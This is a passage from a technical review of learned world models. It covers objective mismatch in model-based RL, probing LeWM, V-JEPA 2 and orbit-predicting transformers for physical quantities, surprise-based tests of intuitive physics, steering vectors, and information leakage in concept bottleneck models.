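A more accurate world model does not always lead to higher reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traced this to training a model for accurate prediction and then using it to maximise something else. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the later work in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen.

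Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the same in a large version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks. The correlation between reward and 30-step consistency across the tasks was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On most of the simulated walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with a consistency close to zero. This model received true states, so the low consistency was not caused by having to learn from camera images.

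LeWM had the opposite problem on CartPole. Its 10-step consistency from pixels was 96.7%, but it earned a reward of only 151. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the 30 steps over which the researchers measured consistency, and small errors have time to grow. A model can also score high on consistency while missing information. When LeWM received one frame instead of three, its 10-step consistency was still 79.4%, although its velocity error was 130%, worse than the control. Most of what it represented was predictable, but it had no usable estimate of velocity.

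Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control requires an accurate model. They tested only three kinds of model, mostly in small worlds without randomness, and do not claim that every world model fails in the same way. Because random actions might have led the models into unfamiliar states, they repeated the main tests on runs produced by each model's own controller and reached the same conclusions.

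### What gets lost between the pixels and the state

Missing velocity explains part of the gap between models given states and models given pixels. When the researchers supplied the true velocities along with the images, TD-MPC2's 10-step consistency rose from 29.6% to 80.8%. DreamerV3 got worse, perhaps because the part that predicts ahead had no access to the added velocities. LeWM's predictions improved, but its reward rose only from 151 to 178.

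Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, trace the velocity problem to LeWM's training target, which is the representation of a single frame. This target doesn't require the representation to contain velocity, and because it comes from one frame, neither a larger network nor longer training can add any information about velocity beyond what can be guessed from position. LeWM's predictor can still estimate velocity by comparing the three frames it receives.

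They examined the published LeWM networks for four benchmark tasks. Linear probes read positions well (R² of about 0.94 to 0.98) but could not read velocities, even from three frames together. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured a velocity error of about 10%, also from three frames, but they used nonlinear probes and a different task, CartPole, so the results may not conflict. Subtracting positions is also a poor way to estimate velocity. Suppose a position probe has an R² of 0.95 and the positions in successive frames have a correlation of 0.999. The typical movement between frames is then 0.045 standard deviations. If the probe's errors in the two frames are independent, the error in the difference is 0.32 standard deviations, seven times as large.

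Existing benchmarks can hide a model's failure to track velocity. In Push-T, a disc pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position, and the standard version damps all motion so strongly that nothing coasts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues turned the damping off and started pairs of runs from the same picture with opposite velocities. The true paths ended more than 230 pixels apart, but LeWM's predictions separated by less than 1% of that distance. This failure is weak evidence against LeWM's design, since the model was trained only on recordings in which nothing coasts.

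The TI-JEPA model encodes position in one set of numbers and motion in another. It computes the motion code from the differences between successive position codes, so a frozen picture always gives a motion code of exactly zero. On a CartPole task that required stopping at a goal, TI-JEPA finished 64% closer to the goal than a comparable model that saw one frame at a time. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, predicted about as well as TI-JEPA in some environments. But it kept position and motion in a single vector, so TI-JEPA would be easier to use for someone who wants to ask about them separately.

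A learned representation can omit information that is visible in every frame. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWM on a scene with two balls. One bounced by itself, and the other moved only in response to actions. The task was to steer the second ball to a target without hitting the first. The more the bouncing ball's position differed between two frames, the more their representations tended to differ (a rank correlation of 0.40). For the controlled ball, the correlation was −0.0008, and planning failed.

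The representation had not collapsed and had met the Gaussian condition, but it largely ignored the controlled ball, which mattered for the task. Functions of the bouncing ball's position may have been enough to fill the available dimensions. The researchers compared only distances, so a probe might still have found a faint trace of the controlled ball, but LeWM's planner also uses distances and would have missed it. The remedy was to train the network to output the objects' positions as well, which requires labels or a separate object detector. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports similar failures, in which LeWM-style representations barely separate different physical states or the results of different actions.

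Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested whether models work when no information is missing. They replaced the CartPole camera with an exactly reversible function that scrambled the five numbers of the true state. The function had zero to three layers, each of which multiplied the numbers by a fixed matrix. Between layers, it shrank negative values to a fifth of their size, so with only one layer the scrambling was linear.

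LeWM solved the task with zero layers or one but failed with two or three, and its consistency also fell. The position error was about 0.5% with one layer and above 1.5% with two. A model trained on pixels also failed, with a position error only slightly above 1%, so swinging up a pole seems to require more precision than one would expect from most probe scores.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

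Planetary motion is a useful test because people have described it correctly in two ways. Kepler described the shape of an orbit, an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton explained that shape by a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them. A network could predict planets' motion with either description, but only Newton's applies to problems that don't involve ellipses.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer received lists of coordinates instead of camera images and predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

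They then tested what the network had learned with an *inductive bias probe*, which measures how a trained network generalises from a few examples of something new. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples of a different made-up quantity that depended only on the true state (the relative positions, velocities and masses). If the network had organised orbits by their physical state, each copy should have made similar predictions for similar states. Instead, the copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

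The researchers also trained the network to predict gravitational force, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and left out distance. The specific formulas mean little, since such a program will return a formula for any set of bad predictions. But when a comparison model was given the true state, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

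A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network may have had no way to learn it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. Since the masses stay constant, the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. It still failed, as did a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

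Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the network's design caused much of this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. The network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so imperfectly. A linear probe could recover a bin's position with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate representation of the planet's position, the network could not accurately compute the planet's distance from the sun.

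Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. Small errors accumulated until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the past positions during training, which made the network better at correcting its own errors. These changes made the predictions accurate, but the network learned Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. When the network received 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

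Finally, they limited the network to the last two positions. The probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. This result makes sense because, for a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r<sub>t+1</sub> ≈ 2r<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t−1</sub> + a<sub>t</sub>(Δt)²,

where a<sub>t</sub> is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that has only r<sub>t</sub> and r<sub>t−1</sub> needs a<sub>t</sub> to get the next position right. With a long history, it can continue the curve instead. The longer history also gave better predictions, since a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler.

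Limiting the history builds in some theory, namely that position and velocity determine what happens next. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. The same limit would not have worked in the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, whose stars had different masses, because two positions give a planet's velocity but at least a third is needed to find the strength of its star's pull.

The two groups also measured different things. A linear probe can find the force inside a network, but the inductive bias probe tests whether the network would apply it to a new problem. The networks limited to two positions might pass that test, but their linear probe scores don't show that they would. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe finds only what a person already knows to look for, so someone who had never heard of force would not have discovered it this way.

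### What a probe can and cannot show

Much of the current interest in probing began with the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board, and found that probes could recover the positions of the pieces from its internal numbers. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked much better when trained to classify each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network had learned something close to the human description of the board, which linear probes could read after this small change in labels.

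Vafa and colleagues also used Othello, measuring how often fine-tuned copies of a network gave the same answer for two move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Training also made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks seem to have kept mainly what they needed to predict a legal move.

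These findings are compatible with the earlier probe results. A network can contain information about the board without relying on it to learn something new, and can contain it even before any training. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if the same kind of simple probe fails on the raw input. By this standard, reading the pole's angle from a network may show that it learned a world model if it received pixels, but not if it received the true angle.

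Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that probing encoded frames can fail to reveal bad predictions. They planned CartPole movements with the true simulator instead of a trained world model. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions and left the encoding perfect, probes recovered the state with an R² of 1 at every noise level, but the reward fell. When they instead added noise to the encoding and kept the predictions exact, the state remained readable and the reward could stay high, but consistency dropped sharply.

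Probes are more informative when applied to predicted representations. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) measures a probe's error on predicted representations and subtracts its error on encoded frames, leaving the error added by prediction. Long rollouts can produce representations unlike any in the probe's training data, so some of the measured error may come from the probe. However, latent rollout consistency and the accuracy of the decoded predictions mostly agreed across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

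Tests of surprise can be misleading for a similar reason. Maes and colleagues found that LeWM's prediction error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but not significantly when it changed colour. They took this as evidence of physical understanding, but a jump would also raise the error of a model that only predicts that objects will stay near where they were. Distinguishing physical understanding from this simpler prediction would require a subtler violation of physics, such as a ball that reverses direction in mid-air.

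### Broken assumptions or imperfect training

LeWM's failures seem to conflict with the theorem that LeJEPA, which has a very similar objective, recovers the world state up to a rotation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that their simulated worlds may violate the theorem's assumptions, or that training in practice may not match the theory.

The cart-pole violates the assumptions because its quantities do not change independently and a single frame does not show velocity. LeWM also has far more outputs than the state has quantities. Maes and colleagues suspect that a similar mismatch explains why LeWM did worse than its rivals in a simple navigation task, where it had to spread data with few real dimensions over a Gaussian distribution with many. Half of LeWM's training data in the CartPole tests also came from a skilled controller, and Klindt and colleagues had found that such recordings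 make the state harder to recover.

They also tested how this affects planning with the Reacher arm. They drew a straight line in the representation from a starting picture to a goal picture and looked up the arm positions along it. With an encoder trained on random Gaussian movements, the arm's path was about as direct as one planned from the true joint angles. With an encoder trained on a controller's recordings, the path was less direct. The camera was the same, so the difference came from the training data.

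LeWM's predictor is a less likely cause. In tests by Klindt and colleagues, adding a predictor to LeJEPA hardly changed how well it recovered eight artificial latents (R² was 0.987 or 0.988 with the predictor and 0.989 without it).

The scrambling experiment is harder to explain by broken assumptions alone. The cart-pole's physics were the same with zero scrambling layers as with three, and no information was lost. An ideal encoder could undo the scrambling and reach the same loss, so the best solutions were the same in every condition. The encoder also seems to have been large enough, since undoing two layers takes about ten hidden units of a suitable kind and this version of LeWM had 512. The difference must therefore have come from something about training.

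The two explanations may be connected. In artificial worlds that met all the assumptions, ordinary networks learned to undo a nonlinear g. Where the theorem does not apply, several different representations may have almost the same loss, and the form of the input could influence which one training finds. An encoder that receives the true state can start from coordinates that already suit the physics, whereas one that receives scrambled numbers has to find them. Repeating the scrambling test with LeWM in a world of independent Gaussian latents would help to separate the two explanations. If LeWM still failed with two layers, the main cause would be training.

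## Measurements inside large models trained on natural video

Nobody knows the exact position and velocity of everything in a home video of someone cooking. Researchers who study networks trained on such videos therefore have no complete record of the true state. Instead, they show the trained network artificial clips whose physics they control, or they use real recordings that come with readings from other sensors.

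### V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2

V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, is a JEPA trained on more than a million hours of internet video. A program cuts each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels spanning two frames, and removes many of them. The encoder represents the remaining blocks, and a predictor estimates the representations of the missing ones. A second encoder produces the target representations. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, and training never adjusts them directly, which helps to prevent collapse. V-JEPA 2 has no Gaussian penalty, so the theorem about LeJEPA does not cover it.

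The videos had no labels, but people influenced which ones were used. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source, keeping scenes that resembled those in several existing datasets, most of them about human actions. The filtering raised the average score on their recognition tests by 1.4 points. They later froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot video, including the robot's actions. With this predictor, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects, although none of the training data came from those laboratories.

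VideoMAE-v2 also fills in missing blocks, but its targets are pixels. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) scaled the method to a billion parameters, about the size of the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder. After training, researchers usually discard the pixel decoder and study only the encoder. V-JEPA 2 never had a pixel decoder, so, as *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out, a person can't check what the encoder has kept by looking at a reconstructed picture.

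Even the smallest V-JEPA 2 encoder discussed here, called Large, represents a 16-frame clip with about 1.6 million numbers at each of its 24 layers. Each layer produces 1,024 numbers for each of the clip's 1,568 blocks.

### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible event, psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this design to the first V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In place of looking time they used prediction error, which they call *surprise*:

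S<sub>t</sub> = ‖ẑ<sub>t</sub> − z<sub>t</sub>‖₁.

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the representation of the next few frames, ẑ<sub>t</sub> is the prediction of z<sub>t</sub> from the frames before them, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers averaged S<sub>t</sub> over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average. They did not train the network on the task.

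V-JEPA was correct on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It was correct on 66% in GRASP, which covers more physical properties, and 62% in InfLevel, which uses real footage. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAE-v2 did only slightly better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA model trained on just 128 hours of video scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys.

Results differed greatly between properties. In GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on support (an object with nothing under it falls), compared with 58% for untrained networks. It did not do significantly better than them on collisions or solidity (objects can't pass through each other). Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames separately for each property to maximise the score, though using a fixed number changed V-JEPA's scores little.

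The margins were small. For object permanence in IntPhys, surprise averaged about 0.008 higher for the impossible video in a pair than for the possible one. The standard deviation of surprise across possible videos was 0.016, twice that margin. Comparing two nearly identical videos removes most of this variation, but someone monitoring a single camera has no matching video to compare with.

Scores also fell on harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. V-JEPA scored 53.8% on it, down from 98.3% on the old benchmark, and V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, down from 87.2%. People scored 96.4%.

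In November 2026, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether surprise follows the laws of physics or just certain kinds of motion. They simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case it could stop at the height of the platform or keep falling. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames, and the researchers measured its error on the rest:

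| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The average error was higher when the sphere stopped in both settings, so the error depended on the sphere's path and not on what was underneath it. Hristov and colleagues then chose one threshold using separate scenes and classified every clip with an error above it as impossible. Averaged over possible and impossible clips, accuracy was 81% for the opening but 27% for the platform. About 69% of the possible clips were wrongly classified as impossible, including every one in which the sphere landed normally.

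One explanation is that the network predicts that moving things keep moving. This could also explain the earlier GRASP scores, since a network that always predicts falling would do well on support and badly on solidity. But stillness itself may raise the error. Hristov and colleagues ran a separate test on videos of colliding and sliding objects, and computed the error somewhat differently. They found that repeating a single frame usually gave a higher error than the original clip, while shifting the colours of an entire clip lowered the error.

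The 98% on IntPhys still stands, because each scene in that benchmark consists of four videos, arranged so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. A fixed preference for one kind of motion would score 50%. But the new results show that a high prediction error does not by itself mean that something physically impossible has happened. An engineer who wants an alarm for impossible events would need to test it on crossed cases like the platform and the opening.

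### Where motion becomes readable

Surprise is a single number computed at the end of a model's processing. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined the intermediate layers in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. They froze three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, averaged each clip's representation over all its blocks, and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos.

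In the first layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were right about 50% of the time. About a third of the way through the network, in a region Joseph and colleagues call the *Physics Emergence Zone*, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The jump came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar jump, but the smaller ones had no reliable jump.

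Many things could become easier to read in deeper layers, so the researchers ran the same test on other tasks. They found no such jump for counting objects, classifying photographs or recognising actions. They did find one for detecting shuffled video frames, which suggests that the zone relates to order in time, and perhaps not to physics in particular.

To find out which quantities probes could read at each layer, the researchers simulated a ball rolling in a straight line under an overhead camera. One set of 392 clips combined eight directions, seven constant speeds and seven starting points. In a second set, of 280 clips, the ball started at rest and accelerated. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from the Physics Emergence Zone onwards.

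In early layers, traces of direction were tied to particular places in the image, so a probe trained on one half of the frame failed on the other. After the zone, probes could read direction from single blocks, and a probe trained on one half also worked on the other. The same pattern appeared less clearly in simulated scenes with several objects, where the best R² for the velocity of individual objects was only about 0.35.

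Other studies agree on the broad pattern but not on the details. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six (17%). With a nonlinear probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% a quarter of the way through the network and 54% at three quarters. On another benchmark, its last layer scored best. When the probe could also compare moments in time, the original VideoMAE scored 74% on IntPhys 2, the highest of any network they tested. A network trained to predict pixels can therefore contain information about whether events are physically possible, even though VideoMAE-v2's prediction errors hardly reveal it.

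The same may hold for video generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) probed three diffusion models, which produce videos by removing noise step by step. Linear probes on the best model separated possible from impossible videos with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2 Large. These figures are averages over layers, which lowers V-JEPA 2's score if the first third of its layers contain almost no signal. Still, the generators' starting representations gave only 50%, so the information must arise inside the network.

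### Five expectations from a physics engine

A physics engine, the part of a video game that moves objects, stores a few numbers for each object and uses them for every calculation. Some cognitive scientists think people reason about physics in a similar way, while others think people use separate rules of thumb for different situations. Joseph and colleagues derived five expectations from the first view and concluded that the networks met none of them, though the evidence is stronger for some expectations than for others.

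A physics engine calculates in stages, so a network built like one might first compute velocity and then derive acceleration from changes in velocity. Probes could read acceleration at least as early as velocity. However, every accelerating ball started from rest under a constant force. After half a second, a ball accelerating at 2 m/s² was always moving at 1 m/s, and one accelerating at 10 m/s² was always moving at 5 m/s. A probe for acceleration could therefore succeed by reading speed or distance travelled. A better test would use clips in which balls with the same acceleration start at different speeds.

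Engines also usually store velocity as a horizontal and a vertical component. In the networks, speed and direction became readable at different depths, so they seem to describe what the network computes more naturally than the two components do. This should make the computation easier to explain, since people also describe motion by speed and direction.

The third expectation is that one stored direction serves many purposes, including judging whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues compared the set of dimensions their probes used for direction with the set used to tell possible events from impossible ones. The two sets were nearly at right angles, averaging about 69 to 75 degrees through most of the network. The first set captured 7–13% of the second, which is what chance would give, because in a space of 1,024 dimensions a random set of 136 captures 136/1,024, or 13%, of any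 other.

They take this to rule out reuse, but the network could still compute one quantity from the other. Suppose a cart-pole network stores the angle θ, the angular velocity ω and their product θ × ω as three separate numbers. If leans and turns to the left and right are equally common and independent, a linear probe for "moving away from the vertical" would use only the product. The probe's direction would be at right angles to those of θ and ω, even though the network had computed the product from them. Some impossible events in IntPhys, such as a cube turning into a cone, also have little to do with direction of motion.

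Another experiment gives better evidence that the two are separate. Within the Physics Emergence Zone, Joseph and colleagues blocked *attention*, the mechanism by which one block draws on information from others, between blocks that were close together. The results depended on which connections they blocked:

| Connections blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
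| none | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| nearby in both space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking nearby moments left direction fairly readable, but accuracy on the judgement fell almost to chance. Blocking a smaller neighbourhood in both space and time made direction nearly unreadable but left some of the judgement intact. The two seem to depend on overlapping mechanisms, though neither seems to be simply derived from the other.

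The fourth expectation is that each quantity takes up only a few dimensions. To count them, the researchers trained a probe for direction, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on the rest, and repeated this until the probes failed. Direction took 40 to 50 dimensions in the zone and up to 80 near the output. The possible-or-impossible judgement took about 20.

They also tried to change the direction by editing the representation. For clips of balls rolling in eight directions, they made edits intended to have all the probes read 90 degrees, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Before the edits, that probe's readings were 83 degrees from the target on average. Editing the dimensions of one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees. With 20 probes, which cover 40 dimensions because each reads a sine and a cosine, the error was 12 degrees.

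A representation can span dozens of dimensions while encoding only a few independent facts. The constant-speed clips differ only in direction, speed and starting point, which take four numbers to specify, so their representations lie on a surface of at most four dimensions, even if that surface curves through dozens. Klindt and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when an encoder with more outputs than it needed filled the extra ones with nonlinear functions of the two true latents. DSReg's recovery of individual variables relies on a theorem that assumes no extra outputs, so a rotation alone is unlikely to gather the information about direction into one or two coordinates here.

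Finally, after the zone, a ball's direction was readable from blocks all over the frame, not only from those containing the ball, whereas an engine keeps a separate record for each object. This is harmless with one ball in each clip, but with two the network has to keep track of which direction belongs to which ball. The low scores for scenes with several objects may mean that the network does this poorly, or that a linear probe is the wrong tool for separating the directions.

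### Steering with concept activation vectors

In May 2026, Alam reported in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* that adding a single vector could switch a network's judgement between possible and impossible. The network was VideoMAE-base, a small, 12-layer version of the original VideoMAE.

A *concept activation vector* is a direction in a representation that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Alam trained a linear probe on possible and impossible IntPhys videos. The probe multiplies the averaged representation z by a vector of weights w and adds a constant b, and a higher score means "impossible". The concept activation vector is v = w/‖w‖. During a later run, Alam added αv to the representation of every block. The probe then classified every test video as impossible when α = 5 and as possible when α = −5.

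The probe that supplied the vector also supplied the judgement, so the result follows from arithmetic. After the addition, the score is

w · (z + αv) + b = w · z + b + α‖w‖.

A large enough α always gives "impossible", whether or not the network uses this direction. Alam also found that adding the vector had an effect at any layer up to the sixth, where the probe was attached, but not at later layers. Alam concludes that physical plausibility is localised there, but the same pattern would appear for any concept, because a change in a later layer cannot affect an earlier one.

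There was also little sign of a jump, with probe accuracy at 69.8% at the first layer and 70.1% at the best. Joseph and colleagues had not found a reliable jump in small VideoMAE-v2 networks either.

Their own steering test was stronger because a separate probe read the result, but it showed only that the representation had changed, not that the network would predict a different future. For V-JEPA 2, one could pass the edited representation to a predictor and check whether the predicted ball moves in the new direction. For VideoMAE, one could decode it into pixels, which Alam suggests as a next step.

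### Adding measured quantities to training

If a network doesn't represent the quantities people want, they can include those quantities in its training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-JEPA*, did this in October 2026 with V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of V-JEPA 2. They used video of driving, robot arms and human movement that came with synchronised measurements, such as a car's speed or the angle of an elbow. The network continued its usual training, but a small additional network also had to estimate the measurements from its representation at each moment. The total loss was

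L = L<sub>JEPA</sub> + λL<sub>time</sub>,

where L<sub>time</sub> is the error in the estimated measurements and λ was 0.1 or 0.2. Afterwards the researchers discarded the additional network, froze the encoder and trained new probes. The encoder received only video throughout. A control network had the same further training on video but no measurements.

The control scores also show how much of the physical state a network can learn from real video without being told what to measure. Probes of the control network recovered car speed and acceleration with an average R² of 0.71, the robot's motion and gripper with 0.42, and human body motion and joint angles with 0.23. When training included the measurements, these scores rose to 0.85, 0.73 and 0.35. R² also rose from 0.78 to 0.85 for steering and sideways motion, which were left out of the training, perhaps because they are closely related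 to speed and acceleration. Several probes were combined to reconstruct a car's path in rain, which the training videos did not include, and the average error at the end of the path fell from 4.2 metres to 1.9.

Some of the gains depended on the camera. With fisheye views that were not in the training data, R² for the robot's motion and gripper was 0.09, compared with zero for the control. Making speed and joint angles easier to read did little to improve detection of GRASP's impossible events, where accuracy rose by 2.2 points to 57.8%. It may not improve predictions either. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) cites a related method, JEPA-x, as evidence that training on the true state can make that state easier to read without improving forecasts. In *Time-JEPA*, probes predicted measurements up to a second ahead more accurately, but they were trained to do so from the encoder's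 output, so this result does not test the network's own predictor.

### Explaining motion with quantities people chose

In the steering test, a single linear probe recovered the direction of a rolling ball from V-JEPA 2 with an R² of 0.99. But an engineer can't label any single number in the network "direction", and changing the one or two dimensions that her probe reads would hardly change another probe's output. To connect the network to an ontology with entries for speed, direction and "possible", she has to train a separate probe for each entry.

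As with force in the planetary networks, researchers could find only the quantities they thought to test. They took speed, direction and acceleration from textbook mechanics, and the designers of IntPhys chose to label vanishing objects, changing shapes and broken paths all as "impossible". A network could instead organise motion mainly by how soon each object will leave the picture. That time depends on position, speed and direction, so probes for all three might partly succeed without revealing it. Likewise, a network's failure to match a physics engine is evidence only against one set of variables and one way of storing them. The network could still have a compact description of motion in terms that people don't use.

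## Systems that are given human concepts in advance

An engineer can avoid much of the work of fitting and testing probes by choosing the quantities she wants before training and training the network to output them. If she trains one output to be the pole's angle, she doesn't have to find the angle among 192 unnamed numbers or work out its sign. She can also write rules that use the angle, correct it when it is wrong, and reuse it in another task.

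Giving a network human concepts in advance requires someone to list the concepts and usually to label examples of them. The network then has no dedicated way to represent anything the list leaves out. It may also learn the wrong meaning for a concept's name, and this mistake is easy to miss because people tend to trust an output labelled "pedestrian".

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design of this kind. A *concept bottleneck model* has two stages. A network g computes a value for each named concept from an image x, and a second function f computes the answer from those values alone:

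ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ).

To grade arthritis in a knee x-ray, for example, g estimates concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and f turns them into a grade. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that value, and f will compute a new grade. The change in grade shows how the model depends on the concept, not what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed a real spur.

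Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train g, which estimates the concepts, and f, which predicts the answer from them. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values, and in sequential training it learns from g's estimates. Joint training trains both at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network (a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, compared with 0.44). On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour, the ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of birds, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%. One likely reason the bottleneck models compared better on x-rays is that radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list was nearly complete. The bottleneck models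 got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong. Correcting concept mistakes by hand made the final answers more accurate.

Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. With such labels, a network can learn to output "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images, although the models predicted them well.

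Labeling images by hand is also expensive, so some newer methods have a language model write the list of concepts and use CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, to label the images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that these labels are only as reliable as CLIP, which may get the concepts in an individual image wrong.

### Leakage

A concept's value can carry information that its name does not declare. Researchers call this *leakage*. Suppose a cart-pole network has a single concept, "upright", and has to choose which way to push. If the pole leans left and right equally often, knowing whether it is upright says nothing about the right push. But the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and joint training could produce the following values:

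| True state of the pole | Value of "upright" | Rounded value | Correct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright, leaning left | 0.95 | 1 | left |
| upright, leaning right | 0.85 | 1 | right |
| not upright, leaning left | 0.15 | 0 | left |
| not upright, leaning right | 0.05 | 0 | right |

The rounded concept is always correct. But the unrounded value carries one bit of information about the push, which the true concept does not, and f can compute the push exactly from that value.

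Training strongly favors this. Using values of 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 1 raises cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outputs, by about 0.11 on average. With λ = 0.01, the weight Koh and colleagues used for their joint bird model, this adds only 0.001 to the total loss. Knowing which way to push lowers the other part of the loss by 0.69.

Leakage can also turn a correction into a mistake. An engineer who sees a value of 0.85 for a pole that is clearly upright might set it to 1. The second stage would probably treat 1 like 0.95 and push left, although the pole is leaning right.

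High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also stresses. Its example is a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the value of "young".

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more information a predicted concept carried about the answer than its true value did. The original bottleneck scored 0.05 and a probabilistic version 0.11. A design called ECBM scored lowest, at 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so an explanation in terms of those concepts would still be false. These figures come from a single training run of each design. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on artificial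 data that leakage also depended strongly on the number of input features and concepts.

The simplest remedy is to round the concepts before f receives them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on information. In the cart-pole example, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1, and the controller can only guess which way to push. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing everything through the named concepts can substantially reduce accuracy, so several designs also let f use unnamed information from the image. For the cart-pole, it would be better to add the concept "leaning left". Leakage can thus mean that the vocabulary is incomplete, though it doesn't show which concept to add.

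### When a learned variable matches a person's concept

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define what it takes for a name to apply to a learned variable. They imagine a person with a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the network's variables. She turns the knob for "angle" and watches which variable changes. She can transfer the name if two conditions hold:

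- The variable responds to only one of her concepts. As long as the angle stays the same, changing anything else leaves the variable unchanged.
- The variable always rises or always falls as the concept increases, at least on average if there is noise.

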